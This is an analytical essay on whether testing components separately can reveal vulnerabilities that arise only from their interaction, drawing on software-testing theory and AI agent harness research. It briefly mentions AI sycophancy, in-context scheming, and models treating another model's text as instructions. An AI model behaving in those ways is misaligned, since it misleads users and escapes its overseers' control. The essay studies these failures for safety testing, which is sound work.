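# Can Testing Components in Isolation Find Vulnerabilities That Arise Only When They Interact?

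## What an interaction-only vulnerability is, and what counts as testing in isolation

Engineers usually test the parts of a large system separately before joining them. Sometimes every part passes but the system still does something it must not do, because the fault lies in how the parts interact. Software developers have dealt with such failures for decades. These failures now also matter for the safety of AI agents, which are programs that let a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) take actions such as sending messages or making payments.

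*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that lets members of an authorised group use the bank accounts on a list. The members' names are in the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the language model reads with every task. The list of accounts is in the agent's memory, a store of facts from earlier tasks. One update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and one update to the memory adds an account labelled BoA to the list. Either update alone does no harm, because Bob can use the account only if he is in the group and the account is on the list. When both updates are installed, he can use it.

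The prompt and the memory are *components*, parts that someone can run and test separately. A model, a tool, an adapter (a small add-on that changes how a model behaves) or a whole agent can also be a component, and the boundaries between components are partly a matter of choice. The *assembled system* is the components connected as they will be in use. Zhang and colleagues call the prompts, memory, skills and tools around a language model the *agent harness*. A component's *environment* is everything that sends it inputs or receives its outputs, including the other components. The memory update changed the prompt's environment without changing the prompt itself.

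Whether anything went wrong depends on a *specification*, a statement of which outputs are allowed after which inputs. Bob's access is a violation only if someone requires Bob to stay out of that account. Reich (2018), in *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality*, classes security as a relational property because nobody can define it without referring to something outside the system. Cryptographers, for example, define it against an adversary with specified computing power and information.

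Specifications of single components tend to leave out facts that matter to other components. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, describes a case that Garlan and colleagues reported in 1995, in which they built a system from components designed for reuse. The message protocols did not match, and several components each contained code to run the main event loop, the part of a program that waits for events and hands them out. The makers had documented their components in good faith but did not know which attributes would clash with someone else's. A later case in the paper concerns software that measures semiconductor wafers. When its developer, Binns, changed some data that the component collected for its own internal use, other teams complained because their programs had come to rely on it. Fixing a bug could also make the assembled system worse,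 even though it made the component more correct by its own specification, because a downstream program that already compensated for the bug would then overcompensate.

An *interaction-only vulnerability* is a violation that the assembled system can produce but that no single component, or smaller set of the components, produces by itself. The condition on smaller sets ensures that only components needed for the violation are counted. If Bob's group membership and the new account are enough for the violation, adding a calendar tool does not make it a three-component vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues found 43 failing pairs of updates and 18 failing triples. They counted a triple only if all seven lesser configurations (no update, each update alone, each pair) stayed safe.

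A prompt never runs with nothing around it, so testing an update "by itself" in those experiments meant applying only that update to a harness otherwise in its original state. Each update had therefore passed a test only in the original environment.

The definition also excludes some failures that people commonly call systemic. *TrinityGuard* (2026), a framework for safeguarding multi-agent systems, includes cascading failure among its system-level risks. A cascade can start when one agent gives a wrong output and the agents that depend on it fail in turn. If testing the first agent alone would have revealed the wrong output, the root cause is an ordinary component fault, however far the damage spreads.

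### Three readings of isolated testing

Software engineers distinguish levels of testing by what they test. In the IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024), unit testing checks separately testable elements in isolation. Integration testing checks the interactions among elements, often joining them step by step, and system testing checks the behaviour of the whole system. The guide assigns security, among other requirements, mainly to the system level.

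An *isolated test* is a test of one component without the other real components, so the tester has to put stand-ins in their place. *All Green, Still Broken* (2026), an account of testing a web application that uses a language model, lists several: a stored string of HTML in place of a live browser, the default configuration in place of a customer in another market, and a stub (a fake that returns prepared answers) in place of the neighbouring component. Every stand-in is a guess about the environment, and the test is informative only about environments that resemble the guess.

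Claims that isolated testing can or cannot find a vulnerability often don't specify how much the tester may observe and keep. On the weakest reading, the tester keeps only a *pass/fail verdict* for each component. In the Bob example, that record is two passes. Replacing the memory update with a harmless one that adds the office's street address leaves the record unchanged but makes the assembled system safe. Since the same record fits both a safe system and an unsafe one, no way of interpreting it can give the right answer in both cases. Spera (2026) uses this reading in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, which states that validating components one by one and then composing them carries no formal guarantee for the whole.

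Under the middle reading, the tester keeps *sampled behaviour*, meaning what the component did on each of a finite set of test inputs. Suppose the tester runs the new prompt, together with the model that reads it, on twenty invented memories. If one of them contains the BoA account, Bob gets into it, and a tester who knows that Bob should stay out has found the vulnerability without using the real memory. If none of them does, the record doesn't show the problem. So whether the tester finds the vulnerability depends on the choice of inputs. The IEEE Computer Society's guide makes such a choice part of the definition of testing, which uses a finite set of cases selected from a usually infinite domain.

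The strongest reading of "testing in isolation" assumes that the tests record a component's *complete behaviour*, meaning its response to every possible sequence of inputs. The record has to cover sequences because earlier inputs can change how a component responds to later ones. If a component's responses are partly random, as a language model's usually are, the record gives the probability of each possible response. With such a record for every component and a plan of how they connect, one could work out what the assembled system will do without running it, at least if the records cover everything that passes between the components.

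That last condition is easy to violate. *ProtoArena* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in network protocols, includes DNSBomb, an attack that depends on timing relationships among a client and two kinds of server in the internet's address-lookup system. A record of what each of them sends would miss the attack if it omitted the timing.

Nobody knows the complete behaviour of realistic software. Running every test case for even a simple program could take months or years, according to the IEEE Computer Society. This reading is still useful because it sets the upper limit on what isolated testing could reveal. If a vulnerability does not follow from the complete behaviour of all the parts and the plan of their connections, isolated testing cannot detect it, even in principle. If it does follow but the sampled tests miss it, the tester has a search problem, which is a different kind of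 obstacle, even if it may be hopeless in practice.

### Compositional and emergent properties

The statement that safety is "emergent" or "not compositional" often stands in for an argument that testing the parts is useless. Reich gives the two words exact meanings. Let $\alpha$ be a property that assigns a value to each system, and let $comp(S_1, \ldots, S_n)$ be the system that results from joining $S_1$ to $S_n$. The property is *compositional* for that system if some function $g$ exists such that

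$$\alpha(comp(S_1, \ldots, S_n)) = g(\alpha(S_1), \ldots, \alpha(S_n)).$$

A property is compositional if its value for the whole is a function $g$ of its values for the parts. Otherwise, Reich calls it *emergent*. Mass is the standard example of a compositional property, since the mass of the whole is the sum of the masses of the parts. Security is one of Reich's examples of an emergent property, because the security of a composed system generally does not depend only on the security of its components.

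"Emergent" in this sense is a weak term, because an emergent property may still be calculable from properties of the separate parts. Another of Reich's examples is the resonance frequency of an electrical circuit made from a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. The separate parts have no resonance frequencies, so the circuit's frequency cannot be a function of theirs. But Reich also points out that it is a function of other properties of the parts. In the textbook case it is $1/(2\pi\sqrt{LC})$, where $L$ is the inductance and $C$ the capacitance. An inductor of one millihenry and a capacitor of one microfarad give about 5 kilohertz, and an engineer can measure each part separately and calculate that frequency without connecting them.

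The Bob example works the same way if $\alpha$ is the pass/fail verdict. The two memory updates, the account and the street address, show that no suitable function $g$ exists, so safety is emergent there. Yet anyone who reads the list of members, the list of accounts and the access rule side by side can see what will happen. The absence of $g$ shows that isolated testing can't find the vulnerability on the weakest reading of the term. It doesn't show this for the two stronger readings, because a tester who records behaviour has more information than the verdicts.

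### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

Some authors define interaction-only risks as undetectable in isolation. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of risks between language models, defines emergent systemic risk as any collective property that arises from interaction, reduces safety, reliability or accountability at the system level, and "cannot be observed in single-model evaluations". This last condition makes it true by definition that single-model evaluations miss emergent risks. No experiment could count against that claim, because any risk that a single-model test caught would no longer belong to the category. The taxonomy is also inconsistent with its own condition, since it includes sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to) and in-context scheming (covert pursuit of a goal that the model picked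 up from its instructions), and a tester can look for both in a single model.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar definition, describing multi-agent risk partly by saying that such dynamics "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". This is an empirical claim that could be false, but readers can easily accept it without asking for evidence because it is part of a description.

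A more careful version comes from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They write that agents which each pass their own evaluations can still fail as a system, and the Bob example shows that this is possible. They conclude that evaluators should test the system and not its components. This follows only if no better test of the components would have found the failure. That may well be true in practice, particularly for failures that build up over many rounds of interaction, which is the kind Reid and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't follow from the agents having passed the tests they happened to get.

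*ProtoArena*'s criterion is that the harmful effect must arise from the interaction of several participants, and analysis of one component alone "may not reveal" it. In HTTP desynchronisation attacks, a front-end server and a back-end server disagree about where one web request ends and the next begins. A tester could establish separately how each server reads requests, but the criterion leaves open whether anyone would then compare the two on the unusual inputs where they differ.

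The definition of an interaction-only vulnerability is of this second sort, because it refers to what the assembled system and its parts can produce, not what a tester can notice. Whether a tester can detect such a vulnerability is then a factual question that theorems and experiments can help answer, and the answer may differ depending on whether testing provides verdicts, samples or complete behaviour.

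### Why AI agents raise the question

Developers assemble agents from parts that other people supply. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. Nine can load skills, which are bundles of written instructions and scripts that the agent reads directly, and eight can connect to outside tool servers through a common protocol called MCP. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.43 million publicly available skills, nine times as many as three months earlier. By its analysis, about 9% of skills depend on other skills, 15% on software packages and 22% on external services. Skill developers often mention these dependencies only in the running text of the instructions, so someone testing one skill may not know what it will run alongside.

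Sometimes nobody can know beforehand which components will interact. *AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs, points out that agents can discover, install and invoke third-party tools and skills while running, and that individually legitimate tools can form an unsafe chain. In such cases, the assembled system does not exist until it is already in use, so it cannot be tested beforehand.

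The parts also exchange free text. A tester can try every input to a component that accepts only a month number from 1 to 12, but only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to one that accepts a paragraph of English. A small change in wording may also change the response. Bisconti and colleagues note that messages between models often come with no guarantee about what they mean, and that a model may treat text from another model as an instruction.

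Interaction-only vulnerabilities do not require large networks of agents. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected several agents by design, and that when they did, one agent typically handed the whole task to the next with little back-and-forth. But a single agent with a prompt, a memory and a few tools is already an assembled system, and Bob needed only the prompt and the memory.

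## Theory: what isolated tests leave undetermined

Testing components separately can leave the safety of the assembled system undetermined for several reasons. Some apply only if the tester keeps just the pass/fail verdicts, but another applies even if the tester has run every component an unlimited number of times.

### Safe verdicts do not add up

The theorem in Spera's paper is about capabilities, which are things a system can do, such as querying a database or booking a flight. Rules connect the capabilities, so a system that has everything a rule requires also gets what the rule yields. The *closure* of a set $A$ of capabilities, written $cl(A)$, is everything a system can reach from $A$ by applying the rules until they yield nothing new. The specification forbids some capabilities, and $A$ is safe if its closure contains none of them.

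Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and the forbidden $f$, and a single rule:

$$u_1 \text{ and } u_2 \text{ together yield } f.$$

A component that has only $u_1$ can't apply the rule, because $u_2$ is missing. So $cl(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}$, which is safe, and likewise $cl(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}$. A system that has both can apply the rule, so $cl(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$, which is unsafe because it contains $f$. In the Bob example, $u_1$ is Bob's membership of the group, $u_2$ is the account's place on the list, and $f$ is Bob's access to the account.

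The failure depends on the rule having two preconditions. If every rule had only one, anything reachable from $A \cup B$ would trace back, rule by rule, to a single starting capability in $A$ or $B$. The set containing that capability would be enough to reach the same thing, so $cl(A \cup B) = cl(A) \cup cl(B)$, and the union of two safe sets would always be safe.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), a follow-up paper, restates the theorem in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases, and concludes that safety is non-compositional in any system with rules that have several preconditions. That is too strong, because such a rule may have a harmless result, as when a flight booking and a hotel booking together yield an itinerary. Safety is non-compositional exactly when some *minimal unsafe set* has two or more members. A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that together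 reach a forbidden outcome, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. Any member of a larger set like this is safe alone, and the rest are safe together, but their union is unsafe. If every minimal unsafe set has just one member, checking the capabilities one at a time is enough.

Rules with several preconditions are common. Spera found such dependencies in 42.6% of 900 task records from two public benchmarks for tool-using AI. These were ordinary dependencies, not dangerous ones. Spera also reports that one planner committed "AND-violations" in 38.2% of the cases with such dependencies, by taking a step before all its preconditions were present. The follow-up paper describes each violation as two safe sets whose union reaches something forbidden, but the original experiment counted steps taken too early, whether or not they led to anything forbidden.

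Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians already knew that combining facts can trigger rules that neither fact triggers alone, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless privileges into a harmful one. Spera claims novelty for applying this to AI agents and concluding that better component-level checks can't remove the failure. But the theorem rules out only the weakest form of isolated testing, in which checks return just a verdict. A tester who records which capabilities each component has, and who knows the rules, can calculate the closure of the union without assembling anything, and Spera's paper contains a fast algorithm for doing so.

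### A search guarantee that fails on the same example

Spera's paper also contains a theorem that would help anyone who has to choose which capabilities to examine, but it is false. It concerns the number of capabilities that a system gains when someone adds new ones to it, and states that this gain is *submodular*, meaning that returns diminish: adding an item to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. If $g(X)$ is the number of capabilities in $cl(X)$, submodularity requires, for any sets $X$ and $Y$,

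$$g(X) + g(Y) \geq g(X \cup Y) + g(X \cap Y).$$

Let $X = \{u_1\}$ and $Y = \{u_2\}$, as in the proof above. The closures of the empty set, $\{u_1\}$, $\{u_2\}$ and $\{u_1, u_2\}$ have 0, 1, 1 and 3 members. The left side is $1 + 1 = 2$ and the right side is $3 + 0 = 3$, so the inequality fails. Spera's proof treats closure size as a rank function, which would have diminishing returns, but closure size doesn't in general.

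The problem extends beyond this example. Let $X$ and $Y$ be any two safe sets with an unsafe union, and replace each by its closure, which is also safe. The intersection of two closed sets is closed, so $g(X \cap Y)$ is the number of members that $X$ and $Y$ share. The closure of the union contains everything in $X$ and $Y$, plus at least one forbidden capability that is in neither. The right side of the inequality is therefore larger than the left by at least one. So any example of the theorem about unsafe unions gives a counterexample to the theorem about diminishing returns.

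Spera uses submodularity to justify a greedy search, which always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain. For submodular functions, this search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible result. With three capabilities and two picks, the greedy search still reaches at least two out of three, so the bound happens to hold even though its proof no longer applies. The bound fails in a slightly larger example. Suppose $u_1$ and $u_2$ together yield ten further capabilities, and two decoys each yield one. With two picks, the greedy search chooses the decoys, because each adds both itself and the capability it yields, while $u_1$ or $u_2$ alone adds only itself. The search ends with 4 capabilities, but picking $u_1$ and $u_2$ would have given 12.

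The same obstacle is well known in the study of social networks. Schoenebeck and Tao (2017), in *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization*, consider how to choose a few people so that a behaviour spreads from them as widely as possible. If someone adopts the behaviour only after two neighbours have, the first neighbour has no effect until the second adopts it too, so returns do not diminish. The greedy method's 63% guarantee relies on diminishing returns, and without them even a rough approximation to the best choice is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient algorithm can find one for every network unless P = NP. A person who needs two neighbours behaves like a collection of rules with two preconditions, one rule for each pair of neighbours, so there is little reason to expect a repair of Spera's guarantee that works for capabilities in general.

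The components' individual effects are therefore a poor guide to which combinations to try. A tester who started with the components that looked most powerful would spend the effort on the decoys and might never test $u_1$ and $u_2$ together.

### Covering the parts does not cover the whole

A *test adequacy criterion* is a rule for deciding whether a program has been tested enough. For example, statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement in the program, branch coverage requires them to take every outcome of every decision, and path coverage requires them to take every route through the program from start to finish. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed eight axioms that any criterion based on a program's code should satisfy, two of which concern how a program relates to its parts.

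The program $P;Q$ runs $P$ and then runs $Q$ on the result. $T$ is a set of test inputs, and $P(T)$ is the set of results that $P$ produces from them. The *anticomposition* axiom requires that the joined program sometimes need more testing than its parts did. There must be at least one case where $T$ satisfies the criterion for $P$ and $P(T)$ satisfies it for $Q$, but $T$ does not satisfy it for $P;Q$.

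Under a criterion that violated this axiom, a program would always count as adequately tested once its parts were. Weyuker objected that testers could then test only the lowest-level modules and skip integration testing.

To show that path coverage satisfies the axiom, Weyuker uses a program $P$ that turns numbers below 11 into 0 and all others into 1, followed by a program $Q$ that checks whether its input is 0. The tests 10 and 11 take both paths through $P$, and their outputs, 0 and 1, take both paths through $Q$. The joined program has four paths on paper, and the tests take only two. The other two can never run, because numbers below 11 reach $Q$ as 0 and all others reach it as 1. So although the example satisfies the axiom, the tests miss nothing that could go wrong.

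Tests can cover every path through two components and still miss a fault in how they interact. Let $P$ set a number $s$ to 0 if the input $x$ is negative and to 1 otherwise. Let $Q$ then calculate $10/s$ if $x$ is even and do nothing if $x$ is odd. The tests $x = -1$ and $x = 2$ take both paths through $P$ and both paths through $Q$ without error, but the input $x = -2$ makes $Q$ divide by zero.

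These two tests also run every statement and take every branch of the joined program, so it is adequately tested under both statement and branch coverage. Weyuker notes that these two criteria, the most widely used at the time, don't satisfy the anticomposition axiom. The axiom is thus a requirement for criteria and doesn't prove that separate tests miss faults. It does give a reason to distrust any criterion under which adequate testing of the parts always counts as adequate testing of the whole.

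Kaiser and Perry (1988), in *INFUSE Test Management*, give a counting argument for the same distrust of isolated tests. If $P$ has $p$ paths and $Q$ has $q$ paths, $P;Q$ may have as many as $p \times q$. A set of $p$ tests, one for each path through $P$, can exercise at most $p$ of these combined paths. Ten components run in sequence, each with two paths, may have 1,024 combined paths, although two tests per component could cover each one separately. They add that components that call each other repeatedly can change each other's running conditions in more complicated ways than a stub would.

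They had expected that programmers could reuse well-tested code in object-oriented programs without retesting it, but concluded that most new contexts require retesting. In one of their examples, a window manager has a method that blanks the screen when it starts. A programmer extends the window manager with a method that puts a picture in the background. Each method works on its own, but running the old one after the new one causes a problem that programmers will miss unless they retest the old method in its new context.

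Kaiser and Perry also report that Weyuker later expanded the list to eleven axioms and pointed out that some criteria satisfy all eleven but are plainly irrelevant to finding errors. Satisfying the axioms is therefore no evidence that a criterion will catch interaction faults.

Weyuker's *antidecomposition* axiom covers the opposite direction, from the whole to the parts. It requires that some program have adequate tests even though the inputs those tests give one of its components do not adequately test that component. Weyuker's example is a sorting routine inside a program that only gives it data already in order. Even exhaustive tests of that program would not show whether the routine can sort, so its good record there is poor evidence that it would work in another system.

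### Adequate for whom?

Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, accepted both axioms as true but thought them of limited use for systems built from components. Rosenblum objected that Weyuker's programs run one after the other, whereas real components call each other through interfaces, and that the axioms establish only that bad cases exist, not what happens in general. Rosenblum also pointed out that the axioms treat adequacy as all or nothing, although testers rarely achieve 100% coverage of anything.

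Rosenblum's alternative defines adequacy relative to the program that uses the component. An adequacy criterion divides a component's possible inputs into groups. Statement coverage, for example, has one group for each statement, containing all the inputs that make the component run that statement. Ordinary adequacy requires at least one test from each group. Rosenblum calls an input *relevant* if the program can send it to the component. A set of tests is *adequate for the program* if it includes at least one relevant input from every group that contains a relevant input.

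Rosenblum proves that a component's tests can be adequate in the ordinary sense without being adequate for the program that uses it, and vice versa. For example, a date routine might wrongly treat every year divisible by four as a leap year, when most century years, such as 1900 and 2100, are not. Tests with 2023 and 2024 run every statement and pass. But if the program uses the routine only for 1900 and 2100, those tests are not adequate for the program, because they include neither year. Adequate tests for the program must include at least one of those years, and either one reveals the fault.

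Relative adequacy directs tests toward inputs that the neighbouring components will send, but the tester still only samples those inputs. If the larger program also sends 2024, that year is a relevant member of the same group, so testing only that year satisfies Rosenblum's definition and again misses the fault.

Weyuker had considered making adequacy depend on expected use but decided against it. In her example, a company tests a text formatter only for secretaries who write letters, and then programmers start using it for code. People tend to start using features that nobody was expected to use, and she thought those users were entitled to a tested program. Rosenblum's definition is better suited to finding interaction faults in a known system, but it is hard to apply before the system exists. Rosenblum acknowledges that a component's developer can't predict all the ways others will use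 it, and that each new use may require more tests.

Replacing one component can also make old tests of the others irrelevant. *Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* describes how the replacement changes the other components' environment, so they may fail even though they have been tested extensively and are unchanged.

*Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* (2023) proposes to remedy this by testing a component on every sequence of inputs that the specification defines, including those that its current neighbour never sends. Under certain conditions, theorems about conformance to specifications guarantee that if every component passes such tests, the whole system conforms too.

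Coverage arguments show that testing each component adequately on its own doesn't guarantee that the combination is adequately tested. They also cast doubt on any sample of behaviour that a tester chose by looking at one component. They don't apply when the complete behaviour of each component is known. For example, anyone who knows that $P$ turns $x = -2$ into $s = 0$, and that $Q$ divides by $s$ when $x$ is even, can predict the division by zero without combining the two programs.

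### Random tests can miss what a neighbour always sends

Suppose that a component fails on exactly one input, and that the tester draws inputs at random from a distribution in which that input has a probability of one in a million. The probability that $n$ independent tests all miss it is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \approx e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

If a component fails on one test input in a million, 100,000 random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it would take about three million tests. Yet the component upstream may send that input on every run, perhaps because it fills every empty field with the same unusual placeholder. The tested component would then fail every time it is used.

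A component's failure rate can depend heavily on the mix of inputs it receives in use, which reliability engineers call its *operational profile*. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models read the official hazard statements for chemical substances from images of web pages. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no errors in 20 runs on substances with one hazard statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with several. If 80% of the substances have several statements, as the paper assumes, the model's overall failure rate is about 34%. If an upstream component passed on a mix in which only 5% had several, the same test results would give a rate of about 2%. The study used only nine substances, so the individual rates are rough, but a different mix would change the overall rate for any component that fails more often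 on some inputs than others.

A tester can do much better by testing with the upstream component's actual outputs. In the one-in-a-million example, the first such test would find the fault. But this requires access to the upstream component, or a good guess about it, and the work must be repeated when that component changes. The tester also can't try every free-text input, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ sequences of just ten words.

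A finite set of tests can reveal a vulnerability if it happens to include the bad input. But if it leaves any input untried, it can't prove that there is no vulnerability unless the tester knows something that connects the untested inputs to the tested ones, such as that the component treats all numbers above 100 alike. Without such knowledge, two components could respond identically to every test and differently to an untried input, with only one of them doing harm. Complete behaviour doesn't have this problem, because it includes the response to every input.

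### Hidden shared state

Even knowing each component's complete behaviour in isolation is not enough if something the tester can't see influences several components at once. Suppose two controllers, $A$ and $B$, each decide on every run whether to open their own valve (1) or keep it closed (0), and the specification forbids opening both valves together. On each run, the hardware draws a new random bit, which both controllers read but the tester can neither see nor set. $A$ always outputs this bit. $B$ outputs the opposite bit in the safe design and the same bit in the unsafe design.

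| Shared bit | Output of A in both designs | Output of B in the safe design | Output of B in the unsafe design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

$A$ behaves like a fair coin when run alone, and so does $B$, whichever design it comes from. Every possible pair of separate records is equally probable under the safe and unsafe designs, so no statistical method can use these records to tell the designs apart, however many runs they cover. But the two valves never open together in the safe design, while in the unsafe design they open together on half of all runs.

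The difference exists only in the joint record, which lists what $A$ and $B$ did on the same run. A tester could detect it in a few runs by running both controllers at once and comparing their logs, but that would no longer be isolated testing.

If the tester can set the bit, four isolated runs are enough: $A$ with 0, $A$ with 1, $B$ with 0 and $B$ with 1. The results fill in the table for whichever design the tester has and show whether the valves can open together. If the tester can see the bit but not set it, a few more runs are enough. In both cases the bit is an ordinary input, and the records of $A$ and $B$ include how each responds to it. The tester failed before because this input was missing, and testing the controllers separately does no harm once it is available.

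The same gap affects estimates of reliability. Suppose that a task passes through several stages and succeeds only if every stage does. *Odds Law* (2026) contains a proof that the reliability $\rho$ of the whole chain then lies within these bounds, where $\rho_i$ is the reliability of stage $i$:

$$1 - \sum_i (1 - \rho_i) \leq \rho \leq \min_i \rho_i.$$

Ten stages that each succeed 95% of the time can form a chain that succeeds anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the figure is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. But whether the errors are independent can't be determined from the separate success rates, because it depends on which stages fail on the same run.

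The assumption that components fail independently is doubtful for AI agents. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that even agents built on different models typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and some of their training data. In their experiment, three models voted on each hazard statement. From the models' separate failure rates, and assuming independence, they estimated that the voting system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests. A fit to the actual votes gave 1.2% to 5.0%. If failures were independent, the two weaker models should also have both failed on about three runs, but they never did. This is only weak evidence against independence, because failures clustered on particular substances and there was a 4 in 7 probability that they would not overlap at all by chance.

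The vote's one wrong result had a cause that the calculation did not include. A server error removed one model's answer, the fallback rule then required the remaining two to agree, and one of them had left out a hazard statement. Someone who knew perfectly how each model behaves could not have predicted this without also knowing the fallback rule, which is part of the plan for connecting the components.

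### What is impossible

No method can infer whether a whole system is safe from its components' pass/fail verdicts alone, unless the system is known to have no minimal unsafe set that spans several components, because a safe system and an unsafe one can produce the same verdicts. Nor can any method infer safety from separate records of the components, however long or detailed, if the difference between a safe design and an unsafe one is a hidden influence on several components. If the tester can see or set everything the components share and knows how they connect, the components' complete behaviour does determine whether the whole is safe, but real testers have only samples of that behaviour.

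## Theory: when passing isolated tests does guarantee the whole

Nobody knows the complete behaviour of realistic components, but developers often have specifications for them. If tests could establish that each component meets its specification, and if the specifications were compatible, developers would not need to test the assembled system against the same requirements. Researchers in *model-based testing*, which automatically generates tests from a formal specification, have proved a theorem of this kind.

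### What it means to conform

The theorem's standard of correctness is *input/output conformance* (*ioco*). *Quiescence in Concert* (Brandán Briones, van den Bos and Gerhold, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for systems that may respond to the same input in different ways.

A specification for ioco is a diagram of states. Each step from one state to another carries the label of an input or an output. A *trace* is a sequence of labels that one can read off by following steps from the starting state. An implementation $i$ conforms to a specification $s$ if, after every trace $\sigma$ of $s$,

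$$out(i \text{ after } \sigma) \subseteq out(s \text{ after } \sigma),$$

where $out$ is the set of outputs that may come next. The implementation may output only what the specification allows at that point, but it need not be able to produce everything on the list. If the specification allows either tea or an error signal, a machine that always makes tea conforms. Silence counts as an output too, and testers detect it by waiting for a set time. So a machine that takes a coin and then does nothing does not conform to a specification that requires a drink.

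A specification's diagram may have no step for an input in some state. No trace then continues past that input, and a conforming implementation may respond to it in any way. Developers use this freedom to avoid specifying inputs they never expect.

### The coffee machine

Van der Bijl, Rensink and Tretmans (2003), in *Compositional Testing with IOCO*, show how this freedom causes problems, using a coffee machine with two components. The money component orders coffee from the drink component after a €1.00 coin and tea after a €0.50 coin. The drink component makes the drink, or sends the money component an error signal if something goes wrong.

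The money component's specification has no step for the error signal in any state, so its implementer may choose what happens. In the example, the implementation returns €1.00. The drink component's specification allows an error when making coffee, and its implementation can report one, so both implementations conform to their specifications.

Now join the two implementations, and separately join the two specifications. Writing $\parallel$ for "running together", the possible next outputs after a €1.00 coin and the order for coffee are

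$$out(i_{mon} \parallel i_{drk} \text{ after } 1.00 \cdot \textit{make coffee}) = \{\textit{coffee}, \textit{error}\}$$

$$out(s_{mon} \parallel s_{drk} \text{ after } 1.00 \cdot \textit{make coffee}) = \{\textit{coffee}\}.$$

The joined implementations may output an error where the joined specifications allow only coffee. The whole does not conform, although both parts do.

The drink component's own specification allows the error signal, but the joined specification forbids it because of how diagrams are joined. A message can pass between two components only if the sender has a step for sending it and the receiver has a step for receiving it. The money component's specification has no step for receiving the error signal, so the signal drops out of the joined diagram. Joining the specifications thus treats a missing input as a message that cannot occur, which is incompatible with testing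 a single component, where a missing input means that anything may follow.

The consequence is harmless in the coffee machine, since reporting an error and returning the coin is sensible. *Compositionality in Model-Based Testing* gives a more dangerous example, a car with an obstacle sensor and a parking controller. The controller's specification has no step for a warning beep that arrives after the sensor has reported that the way is safe. If a person then walks behind the car, the sensor beeps but the controller continues parking, even though both components conform to their specifications.

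### The theorem

Van der Bijl and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if both specifications cover every input in every state. In that case,

$$i_1 \text{ ioco } s_1 \;\text{ and }\; i_2 \text{ ioco } s_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; i_1 \parallel i_2 \text{ ioco } s_1 \parallel s_2.$$

Suppose the joined system follows the joined specification for a while and then produces an output that the joined specification does not allow. Exactly one component can have produced that output, because the theory requires components to have separate output labels. If we delete from the record of the run everything that this component neither sent nor received, what remains is a trace of the component's own specification, followed by the bad output. If the component's specification had allowed that output, the joined specification would have allowed it too, because the receiver's specification covers every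 input and so can't block it. The component has therefore broken its own specification, and a tester who gave it the same inputs in isolation could see it do so. If the failure is an unexpected silence, at least one component was silent when its own specification required an output.

Under these premises, if the combined system violates the joined specification, at least one component also violates its own. This is the strongest argument against the view that isolated tests cannot, in principle, detect faults that appear when components interact. It is consistent with Weyuker's axioms, which concern whether a set of tests covers enough of a program, not whether the program conforms to its specification.

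The theorem does not hold in reverse. As van der Bijl and colleagues point out, a faulty component may behave well in a particular system, for example because its neighbour never sends the input that triggers the fault. A fault can also go unnoticed because the joined system counts as silent only when all its components are. If an alarm wrongly stays silent while a display keeps updating, a tester who watches only for total silence will miss the fault. Testing the alarm alone would reveal it, so in this respect isolated testing is stronger.

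Brandán Briones and colleagues address the same weakness by giving each component its own waiting time. With a single waiting time for the whole system, a short one makes the tester declare slow components silent too early, while a long one delays every verdict about the fast ones. Either way, the tester can't tell which component has gone silent. Brandán Briones and colleagues prove that adding the waiting times to each specification and then joining the specifications gives the same result as joining them first and then adding the times, so developers can still work on each component separately.

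### Filling in the missing inputs

Few specifications cover every input, so Van der Bijl and colleagues complete them automatically with a method called *demonic completion*. For each input that the specification leaves out, the method adds a step into a new "chaos" region of the diagram. The component never leaves this region, and every output is allowed there, including silence. The alternative, *angelic completion*, assumes that a component ignores unexpected inputs.

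After demonic completion, the money component's specification has a step for the error signal in every state. The joined specification now allows the error after the order for coffee, and the machine conforms. The theorem now applies, but it guarantees less, because once the error has occurred, the specification also allows the money component to return the coin, keep it, or send orders at random.

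Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Specifications for ioco Testing*, criticise it for this reason. In their drinks machine example, the completed specifications allow the machine to signal that a drink is ready without serving one. Completed specifications are also larger. The one for the user interface grew from 7 states and 9 steps to 10 states and 55 steps, and it no longer showed which inputs its developer had expected.

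Angelic completion can be worse. In the parking example, it would produce a specification under which the controller ignores the late beep, so a car that fails to stop for a person would pass every test. With either kind of completion, someone still has to decide what the controller should do.

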